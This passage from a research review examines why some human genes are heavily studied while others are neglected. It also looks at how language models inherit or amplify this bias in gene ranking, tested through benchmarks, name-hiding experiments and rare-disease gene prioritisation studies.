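| All 430, plus the number of papers on related genes in other species | 0.87 |

Many of the 15 most useful features would have affected how easily a biochemist in the 1980s could find and handle a gene. These include the gene's length, the abundance of its RNA and protein, and how readily the protein mixes with water. Stoeger's team concludes that a few such characteristics, together with the availability of laboratory animals and other model organisms, strongly influence which genes people study.

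But the 15 features also include several measures of how poorly a gene tolerates mutations, which is close to the paper's own definition of importance. Abundant proteins may also be more important. The model therefore shows that a gene's biology predicts its paper count, but not whether researchers studied the gene because it was convenient to study or because it was important. The last row of the table is ambiguous in the same way. A gene might be heavily studied in both mice and humans because mouse research led to human research, or because the gene is vital in both.

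The team also predicted how much the US National Institutes of Health had spent on each gene, and the predictions correlated with estimated spending at 0.70. Adding 3,176 features that described known links to diseases raised the correlation only to 0.73, and the disease features alone gave 0.43. The team had estimated spending by dividing each grant among the papers it supported and then among the genes in those papers. These estimates correlated with paper counts at 0.95, so the result largely repeats the earlier one for paper counts and adds little evidence that funders hardly considered disease.

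Comparisons between similar genes are better evidence that history influences which genes get studied. Related genes often have numbered names, such as AKT1 and AKT2, and the first in a family has more papers on average than the second. More broadly, the 16% of genes that had appeared in a paper by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015.

Pandey, Lu and colleagues (2014), in *Functionally Enigmatic Genes*, came closer to holding the biology constant by studying about 650 genes that are far more active in the brain than in other organs, so low activity can't explain why some were neglected. The most-studied 5% accounted for about 68% of the neuroscience papers, while roughly a sixth of the genes had one paper or none. The neglected genes were just as well connected in networks of genes that are active together. They had nearly as many closely related genes within the genome, an average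 of 2.2 against 3.0 for the best-studied genes, and only slightly fewer counterparts in other species. They had fewer recognisable protein domains, 2.0 against 4.7. The most striking difference was the date of discovery. The median year of entry into the sequence databases was 1988 for the well-studied genes and 2002 for the neglected ones.

COVID-19 had no literature of its own in early 2020, so researchers had a chance to start afresh. In *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns*, Stoeger and Amaral (2020) examined 10,395 research papers released by mid-October 2020. The papers mentioned 3,733 human genes, or 19% of those that code for proteins. Stoeger and Amaral compared these genes with four genome-wide datasets, which had identified genes whose activity changed in patients' lungs, proteins that bind to viral proteins, genes near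 DNA differences associated with infection or severe illness, and genes that affected whether infected cells died.

Depending on the dataset, between 56% and 71% of the implicated genes did not appear in any of the papers. The other 29% to 44% did, compared with 19% of all genes, so being implicated raised a gene's chances of appearing by a factor of about 1.5 to 2.3. But the implicated genes that researchers wrote about had mostly been well studied before the pandemic, while the ones they ignored had received about as much study as a typical human gene. Among the genes that did appear in the papers, the most-mentioned fifth were 3% less likely than the others to have been implicated, yet they got about 36 times as many mentions.

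Some of this attention was sensible. ACE2, the receptor through which the virus enters cells, accounted for 10.8% of the research on human genes. C-reactive protein accounted for 9.7%, but it is a blood marker of inflammation, and Stoeger and Amaral acknowledge that they couldn't tell whether a paper that mentioned a gene was investigating it. Only 48 genes turned up in two of the datasets and none in three, so some of the ignored genes were probably false leads. In an emergency, it also makes sense to begin with proteins for which antibodies and drugs already exist. The pandemic papers are strong evidence that past study influences what researchers choose next, but they don't show as clearly that researchers chose badly.

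### Where the obscure hits drop out

Genes may remain understudied because experiments rarely pick them up, because authors leave them out when writing up results, or because later researchers don't pursue them. To find out which, Richardson and colleagues gathered 148 gene expression papers that together reported 18,295 hits and named 161 of them in titles or abstracts. The hits as a whole had received about average attention in the literature, but the 161 were much better studied.

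This is weak evidence because the 18,295 genes include nearly every protein-coding gene, so the attention they receive is bound to be about average. The 15 CRISPR papers mentioned earlier provide stronger evidence. Their hits made up less than half of all protein-coding genes and had also received about average attention, but the 18 hits that the papers named were significantly better studied. Papers that cited these experiments showed the same preference for well-studied genes or a slightly weaker one. Most of the narrowing therefore happens between the finished experiment and the abstract, although Richardson and colleagues can't identify the exact step.

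Genetic association studies are an exception. The median gene they identified had more papers than 75% of genes, even before authors chose which findings to put in the abstract. This could mean that well-studied genes deserve the attention, at least by this standard. It could also be partly because longer genes tend to have more association-study results.

They then collected 45 factors that earlier researchers had proposed as reasons for neglect and checked each against the hits that authors named. Of these, 33 were clearly associated with whether authors named a hit in at least one type of experiment. The most informative graded factor was the number of existing papers on the gene. The most informative yes-or-no factor was whether the gene appeared in the catalogue of Addgene, a repository that supplies laboratories with plasmids, small rings of DNA that scientists use to put genes into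 cells. In expression studies, authors were about four times as likely to name a hit if chemists already had a compound that affects it.

Many of the 33 factors are correlated, and some result from earlier study, so they are not separate causes. For example, a plasmid usually exists because somebody was already working on the gene. Still, the associations fit the idea that authors choose genes they can follow up with tools they can order, which is a practical reason rather than a biological one.

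Richardson and colleagues found that, since 2001, papers naming a single gene have typically collected more citations when the gene is less studied, even though authors might fear that such papers will go uncited. Stoeger and Amaral likewise found in 2022 that, since the mid-2000s, papers introducing a new gene have been about twice as likely as papers on older genes to become highly cited. However, Richardson and colleagues found a clear relationship in only 29 of the 602 disease topics they checked, and in 27 of those it favoured the less-studied genes. They found no relationship for genome-wide experiments, so naming an unfamiliar hit in one of those papers should make little difference to its citations.

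Citation counts also cover only the projects that produced a paper. A laboratory that spends three years on an unknown gene and learns nothing may publish nothing, so the comparison would leave it out. In 2018, Stoeger's team found that junior scientists whose papers dealt with the least-studied fifth of genes were less likely to go on to lead their own research. The missing projects could be why these career figures look worse than the citation figures.

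### The case that biology explains part of the skew

Eswaran and colleagues found that well-studied genes do differ from others. They compared the 500 genes with the most papers to random samples of less-studied genes, using measures such as dN/dS, which indicates how strongly evolution has preserved a protein.

A cell reads a gene three DNA letters at a time, and each triplet specifies one amino acid, a building block of the protein. Several triplets can specify the same amino acid, so some changes to the DNA alter the protein and others, called silent changes, don't. To calculate dN/dS, researchers compare the same gene in two species. They divide the number of changes that altered the protein by the number of places where such a change could occur (dN), then do the same for silent changes (dS). Natural selection has little effect on most silent changes, so dS serves as a baseline. If the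 ratio is 1, changes to the protein have survived as often as silent ones. If it is close to 0, selection has removed almost all changes to the protein, which suggests that the protein can't change much and still work.

Between humans and rhesus macaques, the median ratio was 0.077 for the 500 most-studied genes and 0.131 for a sample of genes ranked below 10,000. As a rough guide, selection has removed about 92% of protein-altering changes in the first group and 87% in the second. The groups do differ, but both are under strong constraint. The gap in activity was wider, with the median gene in the top 500 almost four times as active, averaged across tissues, as the median gene in the less-studied sample.

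These figures probably understate how different the most neglected genes are. The comparison left out the least-studied genes, those with fewer than ten papers. It also left out genes without a reliable match in the macaque sequences, and Eswaran and colleagues note that young or fast-changing genes are the most likely to lack one. Including these genes might well strengthen the case that researchers study the more conserved genes.

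Conservation does not necessarily make a gene deserve more papers. Eswaran and colleagues interpret the differences mainly as a sign of how easy genes are to study. A conserved gene usually has a counterpart in mice or flies, and a gene that is active in many tissues is more likely to be active in the cells a laboratory already grows.

The differences are also too small to account for the skew. Eswaran and colleagues modelled paper counts for 17,353 genes using each gene's activity, evolutionary age and tissue specificity. A rise of one standard deviation in activity was associated with about 62% more papers. By that estimate, a gene two standard deviations above average would have roughly seven times as many papers as a gene two standard deviations below. Gene age would add another factor of about two. Actual paper counts differ by factors of thousands. The 15-feature model from 2018, which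 could combine its features in more complicated ways, did much better, but its correlation of 0.61 still leaves more than 60% of the variation in ranks unexplained.

The 500 most-studied genes are younger on average and more tissue-specific than a sample from the rest of the top 10,000. This is the opposite of what we would expect if older, more broadly active genes attracted more research. The top 500 are more alike medically, with an unusual number of links to cancers, lung disease and vascular disease. Those links may be the best justification for the attention these genes get, but Eswaran and colleagues caution that genes also accumulate disease links because people study them.

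### Important, easy to study and already studied

Much of the disagreement comes from failing to distinguish between genes that are important, genes that are easy to study, and genes that have already been studied. TP53 is all three. Its protein helps prevent cancer, laboratories have plenty of tools for working with it, and its long record makes it a natural point of reference in new papers. We therefore can't tell from its paper count how much each property contributed.

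Research attention did not follow biological importance for the gene C1orf106, which had the second-strongest genetic association with ulcerative colitis, an inflammatory bowel disease. It was also among the 20% of genes that turned up most often in gene expression experiments, so it wasn't hard to detect. Yet Stoeger and colleagues reported in 2018 that nobody had followed it up until shortly before they wrote. A laboratory then isolated the proteins that bind to it and found that it helps regulate the stability of the junctions between epithelial cells, such as those lining the gut. The experiment was feasible and the genetic association was a good reason to do it, but C1orf106 had no earlier research to attract scientists to it.

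TERT encodes part of telomerase, an enzyme that helps cells keep dividing. Its RNA is undetectable in most adult tissues, and genes with that trait usually have few papers. Researchers study TERT heavily despite this inconvenience because they learned that its absence restrains excess cell growth. IPO9, which helps carry proteins into the cell nucleus, has measurable characteristics similar to those of MTOR, one of the most-studied genes in biology. Stoeger told Lindemann that IPO9 ought to receive about as much study as MTOR. IPO9 may be less interesting than its characteristics suggest, but its short publication record can't show whether it is, because few people have looked.

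## What it means for a model to inherit or amplify the bias, and how to measure it

A language model asked to choose between MTOR and IPO9 as a drug target would probably choose MTOR. Its training text might contain too little about IPO9 for the model to judge that gene. Or the model might have enough information on both genes and still lean towards the familiar name. It might also choose MTOR for good reasons but be overconfident in that choice. A test that detects one of these problems can easily miss the others.

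### Ignorance, preference and overconfidence

Suppose that 1,000 genes in a set of 10,000 are well studied, and that 500 genes in the set affect some trait, including 150 of the well-studied ones. A model has learned exactly which well-studied genes affect the trait, but it has learned only that roughly 4% of the other 9,000 do, which is correct. If a scientist asks the model for 100 genes that affect the trait, its best answer is 100 of the 150 well-studied ones. All its picks are right and it hasn't overrated any gene, but the list contains none of the little-studied genes that make up 70% of those affecting the trait.

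So a model can produce a list full of well-studied genes simply because it has learned little about the others. This gap is easy to find. *SciHorizon-GENE* (2026), for instance, reports that language models answer questions about well-studied genes much more accurately than questions about little-studied ones.

A model's preference can override information it has learned. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten language models to compare pairs of things, such as the lengths of two rivers, and separately to estimate each value. Comparing these estimates gave the right answer more often than the models' direct choices did, so the models had useful information that their choices didn't reflect. Fame was part of the reason. In a set of questions that balanced fame against the other influences, the models were roughly 10% to 25% more likely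 to be right when the more famous item was also the larger one. The order of the two items in the question had an even bigger effect.

Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, gave models multiple-choice questions and changed only the wrong options. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, chose the right answer 64.6% of the time when all the wrong options were less popular than the right one, as measured by Wikipedia page views, and 55.4% when they were all more popular. Some smaller models showed no such drop; Llama-3-8B, for example, scored about 45% either way. In another test, on questions the models could answer without options, every wrong option was more popular than the right one, so the team's finding that 99.8% of errors went to a more popular answer adds little evidence of bias.

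A model can also be overconfident about well-studied genes without showing any other bias toward them. For example, it might be right about 70% of the time for both well-studied and little-studied genes, and favour neither, but report 90% confidence for the first group and 70% for the second. To detect this, researchers have to compare confidence with accuracy separately in each group.

In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) examined models' confidence in their wrong answers only, because any extra confidence in a wrong answer is unjustified. They asked six models who directed a film, who performed a song or where a basketball player was born, and measured confidence as the probability a model gave to the words of its answer. ChatGPT was more confident in a wrong answer if that answer often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles as the subject of the question. After controlling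 for the fame of the subject and the answer, the correlation was 0.50 for films and 0.66 for songs, but only 0.04 for birthplaces. The answer's fame hardly affected ChatGPT's confidence for songs and slightly lowered it for films, though it raised confidence in three Qwen2.5 models. If the same holds for genes, the number of papers that mention a gene together with a disease may predict a model's overconfidence better than the gene's total paper count.

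### Two reference points

A model inherits the literature's bias if it favours well-studied genes more than the true answers justify because its training text mentions them so often. It amplifies the bias if its picks are more concentrated on those genes than the text is. Measuring either effect requires numbers for the model's picks, which are compared with the true answers for inheritance and with the training text for amplification.

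In the imaginary set, well-studied genes are 30% of the true hits. Suppose they also account for 60% of gene mentions in the training text.

| Share of the model's picks that are well-studied genes | Excess over their share of true hits | Effect on the skew |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 points | None inherited |
| 45% | 15 points | Inherited but dampened |
| 60% | 30 points | Reproduced in full |
| 75% | 45 points | Amplified |

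The literature overstates the well-studied genes by 30 percentage points (60 minus 30). Dividing a model's excess over 30% by that figure gives the ratio of its skew to the literature's, which is 0.5 for the model at 45%, 1 at 60% and 1.5 at 75%. A comparison with the training data alone would not reveal the bias in the model at 60%, because the model adds none. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) points out that an image classifier can be biased even if it doesn't amplify the bias in its data.

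*AssayBench* compares models by their excess over true hits. For each CRISPR screen, it takes the share of a model's top 100 picks that belong to a given set of genes and subtracts that set's share of the screen's actual hits. All the models tested picked too many disease-associated genes. The researchers think this probably reflects how often such genes appear in the training text. But the first imaginary model would also have a large excess, and its only flaw was a lack of information about the other genes.

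A measure of bias also has to account for the list the model starts from. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) criticises an early measure of amplification for ignoring base rates, meaning how common each group already is. If a scientist gives a model a shortlist in which 60% of the genes are well studied, about 60% of random picks will be well studied too. A preference can also be hidden when the well-studied group is small, because a list names each gene only once, even if papers mention it thousands of times. A group of 20 well-studied genes can therefore fill at most a fifth of a list of 100.

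Deciding which text to compare the model with is harder. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) studied Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose training data is public. They compared the gender balance of its generated pictures with that of its training pictures for 62 occupations. The generated pictures were further from an even balance by an average of 12.57 percentage points, which looked like strong amplification. But the training captions often stated a person's gender, especially when it was unusual for the job, as with a female mechanic, and the researchers' prompts never did. When the researchers used only training pictures whose captions resembled the prompts and didn't mention gender, the gap shrank to 4.35 points.

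A model can appear to amplify the bias when it is only reproducing the text most relevant to the question. Suppose well-studied genes get 60% of gene mentions in all of biomedicine but 75% in papers on skin disease. If a model asked about psoriasis gives those genes 75% of its picks, it may only be matching the skin disease papers. Outsiders can't check this for most commercial models, because the companies don't publish the training text.

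### When favouring well-studied genes is correct

In the imaginary set, 15% of well-studied genes are hits (150 of 1,000), compared with about 4% of the rest (350 of 9,000). This nearly fourfold difference is in line with the three- to fivefold gap that Stoeger et al. (2018) found on their two criteria for importance. A model that didn't use this difference would lose information about which genes are likely to be hits.

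Suppose a model knows nothing about these genes except which are well studied. If it picks 100 well-studied genes at random, it should find about 15 hits. If it instead gives them 30% of its picks, to match their share of the true hits, it should find about seven. The first strategy finds more hits, but it also amplifies the skew as much as possible. Specialists might already have guessed many of those 15, whereas about three of the seven would be little-studied genes. Which list is better depends on whether the scientist wants the most hits or wants to learn something new.

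An excess of well-studied genes among a model's picks therefore doesn't prove that the model made a mistake. A better test would be to compare its lowest-ranked picks of each kind. If the little-studied genes near the bottom of the list are hits more often than the well-studied genes beside them, the model could have found more hits by replacing some of the well-studied genes with other little-studied ones.

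A gene's fame can also reflect useful information that the data leave out. *Epistemic Blinding* (Cuccarese, 2026) describes a model that ranked KRAS first among 100 candidate targets for colorectal cancer, partly because drugs against the protein already exist. The table Cuccarese supplied contained nothing about drugs, so the model had gone beyond its instructions, but a drug company would want to know that a protein is druggable.

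### The answer key can have the same bias

All of this assumes that we know the true hits. If curators had recorded 80% of the hits among well-studied genes but only 20% of the hits among other genes, their database might contain 120 of 150 well-studied hits and 70 of 350 little-studied ones. Well-studied genes would then make up 63% of the recorded hits, although their true share is 30%. Judged against this database, a model would look unbiased if 60% of its picks were well-studied genes, and biased against those genes if the share were the correct 30%.

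Gillis and Pavlidis (2011), in *The Impact of Multifunctional Genes on "Guilt by Association" Analysis*, showed that a predictor can score well against Gene Ontology annotations without using information specific to each function. They ranked genes once, roughly by how many Gene Ontology terms each one had, and used that same ranking to predict which genes belonged to each of 10,127 terms. They scored it by the chance that a gene with the term ranks above a gene without it, which is 0.5 for random guessing. The average across terms was 0.90. They stress that the exercise is circular, since they built the ranking from the annotations it had to predict. They leave open whether the top-ranked genes really have more functions or only seem to because of how people study and annotate genes. In a 2013 follow-up, *Progress and challenges in the computational prediction of gene function using networks*,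 Pavlidis, Gillis and colleagues suggest that relying on the Gene Ontology as a gold standard is part of the problem.

Genome-wide experiments are a better answer key, but they are imperfect because researchers decide which traits to screen for and many screens don't cover the whole genome. The test screens in *AssayBench* covered 11,126 genes on average, and study bias could enter if researchers chose which genes to include. When a model picks a gene that the screen didn't test, *AssayBench* skips it. This is fairer than counting the pick as wrong, but it means that some bad picks don't lower the model's score.

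### Scores, baselines and dates

The simplest test is to group genes by number of papers and compare a model's accuracy across the groups. This can reveal a knowledge gap that an overall average can hide. *How Sharp and Bias-Robust is a Model?* (Moon and Ko, 2026) scored four programs that fill in missing links in knowledge graphs. On a graph of English words, RotatE, one of the four, ranked last when every question counted equally and first when questions about rarely linked entries counted for more.

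Sorting genes by paper count can't show that a lack of papers caused the gap. *SciHorizon-GENE* notes that well-studied genes often have meaningful names, which help a model guess, while many others have codes. A name like C1orf106 helps very little. Correlations between how well known a gene is and how highly a model ranks it have a similar weakness. *Survey and Improvement Strategies for Gene Prioritization with Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models gave better ranks to genes with more entries in ClinVar, a public database of DNA variants, but a gene that causes more disease should have more entries.

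A popularity baseline ranks genes only by how often they appeared before. If a sophisticated model can't beat it, the model may have learned little more than which genes appear often. In *AssayBench*, the baseline counted how often each gene had been a hit in earlier screens of the same broad kind. One measure was the share of the top 100 picks that were hits. The baseline scored 22.0%, and Gemini 3 Pro, one of the best language models in the test, scored 22.3%. But this baseline counts hits rather than papers. Much of its strength came from screens for cell growth and survival, where the same essential genes come up repeatedly, so its score reflects recurring biology more than how well studied the genes are. A second baseline that used only paper counts would help separate the two. A model can beat both baselines and still favour well-studied genes too much, because beating them shows only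 that it has learned something beyond those counts.

A temporal split tests a model only on results published after the material it learned from, so the model can't have memorised the answers. *AssayBench* trains models on screens published before 2021 and tests them on screens from after 2021. But general language models have often been trained on text published well after 2021, so *AssayBench* also includes 19 screens published since September 2025. Language models' scores dropped more on these screens than those of a smaller model trained only on the older screens. Gemini 3 Pro also did better on screens with more citations, as we would expect if it had learned published results, though highly cited screens may also have produced clearer hits.

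A temporal split, which tests a model on results published after its training data, doesn't remove study bias from the test answers. The same genes tend to stay well studied, so a model that favours them would be good at predicting which genes appear in next year's papers. Temporal splits are much more informative when the later results come from genome-wide experiments.

### Matching genes and hiding their names

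Researchers can test whether a model favours MTOR over IPO9 for its biology or its fame by comparing pairs of genes that differ in paper count but have similar biological properties, such as activity and conservation across species. If the model consistently scores the better-known gene higher, the matched properties can't be the reason. Lehmann and colleagues similarly balanced their questions. They sorted them by four yes-or-no features, including whether the larger item was the more famous one and whether the model's own numbers gave the right answer, and used equal numbers from all 16 combinations.

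Matching only removes differences that someone has measured, as Lehmann and colleagues acknowledge. TERT would be matched with obscure genes that, like it, are barely expressed in adult tissue, but its link to cancer is a good reason for its fame. Matching on known disease links as well would help with TERT, but genes gain such links by being studied, so the matched pairs would differ less in fame. That could hide some of the bias the test is meant to find.

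Researchers can also give a model the same data with gene names and with neutral labels, then compare its answers. Cuccarese did this for four cancers, each time asking Anthropic's Claude to choose 20 targets from 100 candidates using only the numbers in a table. On average, 16% of the picks changed. KRAS ranked fifth as "Gene_088" and first under its own name. In glioblastoma, a brain cancer, the well-known tumour suppressor PTEN rose from 15th to third when Claude could see the names, while DPP8, which had the strongest evidence of one kind in the table, fell from third to ninth.

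Some of the 16% may be ordinary variation, because a language model can give different lists when asked the same question twice. Both versions found all 11 approved drug targets among the candidates, so this test couldn't have shown that either was better, though Cuccarese takes the result as a sign that hiding the names does no harm.

In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) gave AI agents files of measurements from single cells and ten questions about genes. Without the files, Claude agents answered 87% of the questions correctly, but only 27% when neutral labels replaced the gene names. With the files, hiding the names barely changed their accuracy. Zhang and Li then edited the files to support a different answer. The agents followed the new evidence in 58% of runs when they could see the names and 93% when they couldn't. This is strong evidence that prior knowledge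 competes with the data, though they note that hiding the names also removes other clues from the wording.

Replacing gene names with neutral labels measures the influence of everything a model associates with a name, including true and useful facts. The agents that ignored the edited files often kept an answer that had been correct before the edit. In *GenoMorph* (2026), hiding names lowered a language model's accuracy on questions about genetic disease by about 40 percentage points. To detect a preference for well-studied genes specifically, researchers have to check whether those genes gain the most from being named. A model may also be able to identify a gene from the data that remains. Cuccarese warns that a mutation rate of 42% in colorectal cancer is enough to identify KRAS.

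### Does frequent mention cause the preference?

These tests can show that a model favours well-studied genes, but researchers need access to the training text to trace the preference to it. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) used OLMo, a family of language models whose training data is all public. They indexed 7.4 trillion tokens and counted mentions of people, places, organisations, works of art and products. From a random sample of 5,000 of each type, they kept the 200 with the most mentions and the 200 with the fewest, for a total of 2,000.

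They then asked two OLMo models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, how popular each one was. In one version, the model gave a score from 0 to 1,000. In the other, it chose the more popular of two, and the researchers converted many such choices into a ranking. The table gives the average rank correlation between the number of mentions and each measure of popularity.

| Measure of popularity | All | Least mentioned | Most mentioned |
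|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Smaller model, scores | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Smaller model, pairwise choices | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Larger model, scores | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Larger model, pairwise choices | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.51 |

The correlations in the first column are high largely because the names were chosen from the two extremes. A measure that perfectly separated the 200 most-mentioned names from the 200 least-mentioned, but ordered the names within each group at random, would already have a correlation of 0.75. The other columns are more informative, and they show a weak to moderate relationship that is mostly stronger in the larger model.

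Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgements follow the training text more closely than they follow Wikipedia popularity. They don't report how closely the judgements track page views, so their figures don't test this directly. The figures do show that the larger model's pairwise choices track mentions in the training text more closely than page views track those mentions.

The correlation also can't show that the mentions caused the judgements. Famous people get more mentions because they are famous, and a model could learn of their fame from what the text says about them rather than from how often it names them. The question was also about popularity, so a model that chose the famous person was usually right. The study shows that models learn how prominent things are, but not that they wrongly rely on prominence when someone asks which gene causes a disease.

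*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how mention frequency affects a model's answers by changing the training text. The researchers trained small language models from scratch to answer questions such as which of two countries is larger. Early in training, the models tended to choose the country that the text mentioned more often. Later they went by the order of the names in the question, and finally by the countries' actual sizes. When the researchers selected training text that mentioned all countries about equally, the early preference became much weaker, and the models learned to compare sizes sooner.

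This is the best evidence here that frequent mention produces a preference, although selecting different text also changed the topics in the models' training data. The preference faded with training, but late in training the models were still more accurate when the right answer was the more frequently mentioned country. Chan and colleagues also examined an unaltered 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. At its earliest public stage, mention frequency explained its choices best in 15 of 18 kinds of question, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller or lesser item, where the more frequently mentioned answer is usually wrong.

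When the training text had too few examples of the task, the small models never learned to compare sizes and kept choosing by position in the question. A model that knows little about a group of obscure genes might also choose by position. *Survey and Improvement Strategies for Gene Prioritization with Large Language Models* found that a gene's place in the prompt affects its rank. Researchers who test for a preference for well-studied genes should therefore shuffle the candidates between runs, or they could mistake an effect of order for that preference.

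## What language models know about obscure genes, and how they rank candidates

A model can't rank an obscure gene sensibly unless it has learned something about it. *SciHorizon-GENE* measures that knowledge directly. It collected database records on more than 190,000 human genes, far more than the 20,000 or so that code for proteins, and generated over 540,000 questions from them. It then tested 27 language models on 2,710 of these questions.

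The developers used a gene's symbol as a stand-in for research attention. Predicted genes that have no official symbol yet carry a placeholder, the letters LOC and a number, and have few linked papers. The developers compared these genes with all others on three multiple-choice tasks, in which a model had to pick a gene's full name, chromosomal location or type. They repeated each question with the right answer in every position, so that a habit of choosing the first option wouldn't affect the score. Judging from the published scores, there were 210 questions for each group of genes and four options per question, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

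| Percentage correct | Full name, LOC genes | Full name, other genes | Location, LOC genes | Location, other genes | Type, LOC genes | Type, other genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 27 models | 31 | 90 | 21 | 39 | 51 | 65 |
| GPT-5 | 36 | 99 | 36 | 69 | 54 | 94 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 27 | 98 | 26 | 65 | 60 | 87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 99 | 31 | 63 | 47 | 83 |

The large gap for full names is probably due more to spelling than to biology. A model can match OXTR to "oxytocin receptor" from the letters alone, but a LOC number contains no hint of the gene's full name.

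Location is a better test, because few gene symbols reveal it (C1orf106, on chromosome 1, is an exception). On the locations of LOC genes, 23 of the 27 models scored below the 25% expected from guessing. The gap between LOC genes and other genes hasn't necessarily shrunk in newer models. GPT-4o got 36% of LOC gene locations and 42% of the others right, while GPT-5 got 36% and 69%, so it improved only on genes with proper names.

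Even the location task doesn't isolate the effect of research attention. LOC entries are provisional, so there are fewer settled facts about them to learn. The comparison group includes every gene with an ordinary symbol, whether it has two papers or 30,000, so IPO9 and C1orf106 would both count as high-attention genes. The test shows that models perform very poorly on unnamed genes, but not whether they perform worse on IPO9 than on MTOR. To test that, researchers would have to sort named, protein-coding genes by paper count.

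### Admitting ignorance, and reading up

A model with little information about a gene is less dangerous if its output makes that clear. *SciHorizon-GENE* included questions about synonyms or locations that the databases don't record, for which the correct choice was "no right answer". GPT-4o chose it for 88% of the synonym questions and 91% of the location questions. The figures were 82% and 56% for GPT-5, and 64% and 24% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The small Llama 3.1-8B almost never chose it.

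The developers conclude that newer and larger models are better at this, but in their own results GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4o, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A high score is also hard to interpret by itself, because a model that always chose "no right answer" would get 100%.

Giving models abstracts to read did not reliably improve their answers. The developers asked models to list a gene's Gene Ontology terms, once from memory and once with abstracts of papers linked to the gene. Of the 21 models with both scores, 15 did worse with the abstracts. GPT-5's score fell from 50 to 36 out of 100 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's from 48 to 25, though GPT-4 Turbo's rose from 27 to 37.

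This task was hard because answers had to match the official vocabulary, while abstracts are written in ordinary scientific prose. The developers suspect that models used prominent phrases from the abstracts instead of translating them into standard terms. The result shows that more text does not always help, but it is weaker evidence about whether an abstract would help a model judge if a gene causes a disease.

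### Ranking genes for a patient

A model used to help diagnose a rare genetic disease has to rank candidate genes. A laboratory first sequences the patient's DNA and discards variants that are common, look harmless or don't fit the family's pattern of inheritance. This usually leaves too many candidates. *The application of Large Language Models to the phenotype-based prioritization* (Kafkas, Abdelhakim and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 38 remaining genes per family among 32 families in Saudi Arabia.

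The researchers then give a language model the patient's symptoms and the remaining genes, and ask it to rank the genes by how well each would explain the symptoms. Usually only one gene is the cause, so a common score is how often the model ranks that gene first.

*Survey and Improvement Strategies for Gene Prioritization with Large Language Models* tested how well models could pick out the causal gene in 1,353 patients for whom it was already known. For each patient, the researchers mixed that gene with 4, 24 or 49 others, drawn at random from the patient's other candidates. With 50 genes, GPT-4 ranked the right one first for about 31% of patients, compared with 2% by chance. It did best on children with severe developmental disorders (44%) and worst on patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network (19%), a US programme for people still undiagnosed after earlier investigations. With only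 five genes, it ranked the right one first between 53% and 72% of the time.

Part of the problem was that GPT-4 left genes out of its answers. When given 50 genes, it returned only 52% to 60% of them, and it omitted the causal gene for 18% to 33% of patients, depending on the group, which the researchers counted as failures. If a model tends to drop genes it has no information about, it would omit obscure genes most often, but the published figures don't show which genes it omitted.

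To look for a bias towards well-studied genes, the researchers plotted each gene's average rank against its number of ClinVar entries. The link they found could reflect bias, knowledge or both. The decoys would provide a cleaner test, because a well-studied gene that didn't cause a patient's illness has little reason to rank above an obscure gene that didn't cause it either.

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the utility of large language models for phenotype-driven gene prioritization*, set models the harder task of suggesting genes from a patient's symptoms without a list of candidates. GPT-4's 50 suggestions included the right gene for 17% of patients, which was worse than older specialised tools. Letting the model look up recorded links between genes and symptoms didn't improve its accuracy.

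They also found that models were more likely to suggest highly cited genes such as BRCA1, TP53 and PTEN. The prompts may have contributed to this apparent preference for famous names. The standard prompts included the sample answer "ABC1, BRAC2, BRAC1", in which the last two entries look like misspellings of BRCA2 and BRCA1. Another prompt included PTEN, BRCA1 and TP53 in a sample answer for a patient with a tumour. Repeating the experiment with neutral examples would show how much of the preference remains.

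### Splitting the list

*Survey and Improvement Strategies for Gene Prioritization with Large Language Models* also tested splitting the gene list into small groups to reduce both the bias towards well-studied genes and the effect of prompt order, which gave later genes worse ranks.

In their worked example, they divide 25 genes at random into five groups of five. The model estimates, for each gene in a group, the probability that it causes the disease. They then reshuffle the genes and repeat the process 20 times, so that each gene appears in 20 different groups, and average its 20 probabilities to get a final score:

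S(g) = (1/N) Σᵢ Pᵢ(g)

where N is the number of groups that included gene g and Pᵢ(g) is the probability the model gave it in group i.

The researchers tested the method only on GPT-3.5, because GPT-4 cost much more to run. The method raised accuracy in all three patient groups and helped more with longer lists. The researchers conclude that it overcomes both the effect of order and the bias towards genes that appear often in the literature.

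The method should reduce the effect of order, because no gene is far down a list of five and shuffling gives every gene a mixture of early and late positions. But it probably wouldn't remove a preference for famous genes, because a gene is equally famous in every group. If fame adds 0.2 to a gene's probability each time, its average will also be 0.2 too high. The researchers didn't report the relationship between rank and ClinVar entries after splitting the lists, so we don't know how much of the bias the method removed, if any.

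Much of the accuracy gain from splitting may have come simply from getting the model to rank every gene. When GPT-3.5 ranked 50 genes at once, it returned fewer than 40% of them and omitted the causal gene for 31% to 46% of patients. When it was given five genes, it returned nearly all of them.

The GPT-4 scores are now mainly of historical interest because they come from a version released in November 2023. In *LA-MARRVEL*, Lee, Yao and colleagues (2026) report a system that ranks the right gene first 12 to 15 percentage points more often than established methods do. They attribute most of the improvement to prompts that list the patient's symptoms alongside the recorded symptoms of the relevant diseases. This should help a great deal when someone has already described the disease, but for a gene with no known disease there would presumably be no recorded symptoms to include.

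### How language models compare with a specialised tool

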